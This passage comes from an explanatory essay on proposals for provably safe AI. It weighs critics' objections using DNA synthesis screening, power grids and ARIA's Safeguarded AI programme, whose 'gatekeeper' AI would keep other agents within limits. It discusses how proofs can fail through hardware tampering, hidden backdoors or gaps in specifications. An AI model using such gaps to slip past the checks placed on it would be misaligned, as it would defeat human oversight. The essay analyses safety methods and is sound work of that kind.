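Their main argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true of the mathematical system that a proof describes, but a real machine can differ from it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware too, including sensors and memory, and making it reveal any tampering. This covers more kinds of attack, but the proof still depends on a model of the hardware.

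In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were generating code and proving that it met its specification. AI has since become much better at both. That progress helps much less with world models of biology or society, which depend on measurements and experiments.

### What critics say is missing

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with around a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that many papers promise too much.

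He points out that even a small language model has far too many weights for current tools to verify. This is a strong objection to plans that require a proof about the network itself, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only the network's outputs, like the one for the street.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that using a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

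Moving the problem to a model helps when the model is simpler than the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The model of the street is also simple and has a few numbers that an electrician could check. But for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the model would have to predict how people respond to what they read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI.

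Other critics raise three further objections:

- **Missing models:** nobody has equations that predict what a new virus will do to a human body, or what a false story will do to an election.
- **Unknown starting conditions:** even with perfect equations, a prediction needs data about the present state of the system. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes.
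- **Differences between the proof and the device:** a proof about a design doesn't show that a particular machine matches the design. The machine could have a faulty transistor or a hidden backdoor.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept the point about starting conditions in a footnote. Physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing cautiously for uncertainty. This could produce a valid bound, but for a new molecule the bound might be too loose to be useful.

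The last objection weakens one claimed benefit of these proposals. Proofs are supposed to help parties with little trust in each other cooperate, because everyone can check them. But each party would also need to inspect the machines to confirm that the proof describes them, and companies or governments may refuse to allow inspections.

### What a DNA synthesis machine could prove

A DNA synthesis machine makes whatever DNA sequence a customer orders. Calling such a machine "provably safe" could mean several things, each of which needs a different model.

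| Claim | What the proof has to model |
|---|---|
| The software rejects every order that contains a sequence on a stated list | Text and a list |
| The machine makes only what the software has accepted | The machine's hardware and its protection against tampering |
| The product can't harm people | Human biology, and anything people might do with the product |

The claim about the list can be proved without any biology. An order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a program can compare every stretch of it with the list. Proving that this program never misses a match is similar to proving that the program that sorts the class register is correct.

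The list depends on biological judgment about which sequences are dangerous, which leaves a specification gap. The software will accept a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, and may reject a harmless order that shares a stretch with a listed one. A laboratory could instead use a list of permitted sequences, which would exclude pathogens that are not on it, but also most new research.

The objection about physical devices applies fully to the claim about the machine. The proof about the software would be worthless if someone with access to the machine could send it orders without going through the software.

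Proving that the product can't harm people is much harder. Harm depends on the person as well as the sequence. Most people can eat the proteins in peanuts, but the same proteins can kill somebody with an allergy. Simulation is also very far from being able to show that a product is safe. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple bacterium, while a human body has trillions of far more complicated cells. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that a proof of safety for humans would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

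Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that critics attack this broad claim when the actual proposal was a narrow check on synthesis orders, but the papers contain both. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. A later example in the paper requires the system to reject any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and uses the relationship between molecular structure and disease as its world model. The phrase "provably safe for humans" also comes from Tegmark and Omohundro.

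The critics are responding to a broad claim that was actually made, and they are right that it is out of reach. But the difficulty of simulating a human body is not a reason to doubt that orders can be checked against a list. Critics who call provably safe synthesis machines unrealistic should specify whether they mean the broad claim or this narrower one.

### Power grids

Most of the critics' objections are much weaker for a power grid. Engineers know the laws that govern current and voltage and can state the limits of a cable or transformer as numbers. Demand and weather are hard to predict, but a proof can allow for a range of values for both, as the proof for the street did.

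A safety proof can still fail if its starting conditions are wrong. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) criticises an earlier safety method for assuming that the network's parameters are known. If the records show a thicker cable than the one in the ground, a proof based on them could allow the real cable to overheat. An engineer can check the cable by measuring it, but nobody can measure the state of every cell in a human body.

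The objection about physical devices applies to grids as much as to DNA machines. A faulty sensor can report 100 kW when the load is 250 kW, and a switch can stick. Engineers can include known faults like these in the model, but not faults they haven't thought of.

According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting AI methods that could coordinate large numbers of car chargers, heat pumps and batteries.

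*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) presents a controller for electronic devices that move power between parts of a local grid. A fixed, physics-based step adjusts each action to satisfy the devices' constraints, and the controller also learns during training to avoid unsafe actions. The fixed step resembles the valve's limiter and could support a proof if its equations match the devices, but the learned behaviour alone gives no such assurance. Hussain and colleagues report results competitive with a standard method for calculating power flows.

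The objections apply fully to some of the other applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, such as an AI agent that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. No laboratory can test a model of the whole climate under an intervention that nobody has tried.

Claims about the same machine can be narrow or open-ended. To prove that a household robot's grip never exceeds a certain force, engineers would need a model of its motors and sensors. Proving that the robot never harms anyone, another of the paper's examples, would also require modeling the people in the house, including a toddler who might trip over it.

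### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, set out to test these ideas in practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) promised a demonstration in which AI would have to improve on both the performance and robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains. The demonstration would be in a setting where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the central tool as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits.

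The first grants followed this plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory of world models, specifications and proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine more teams would work on applications. ARIA also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part while it was still selecting an organisation. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

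ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity, though existing projects could continue to their planned end. ARIA had intended the applications to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It says the plan relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and that rapid progress had since ruled this out.

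Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It redirects the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Energy and transport remain possible later applications, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

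By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Under its continuing call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate ARIA partner attacks each verified system.

ARIA didn't cite failure of the world models as a reason for changing direction, so the change doesn't confirm the critics' objections, but it does make the original demonstration less likely. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a method for coordinating many devices within a network's limits among its grid project's outputs, but gives no measured results or proved guarantee. ARIA's account of a project on medicine supply chains describes interviews with more than 80 professionals and a library of mathematical models, also without measured improvements.

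Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start because much of the relevant world is software. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that the programme's formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's first idea for a similar demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

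Even there, a proof relies on assumptions about what an attacker can do and which device is running the software. Ammann lists the assumption about the device as an open problem, because a regulator or customer needs good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in front of them.
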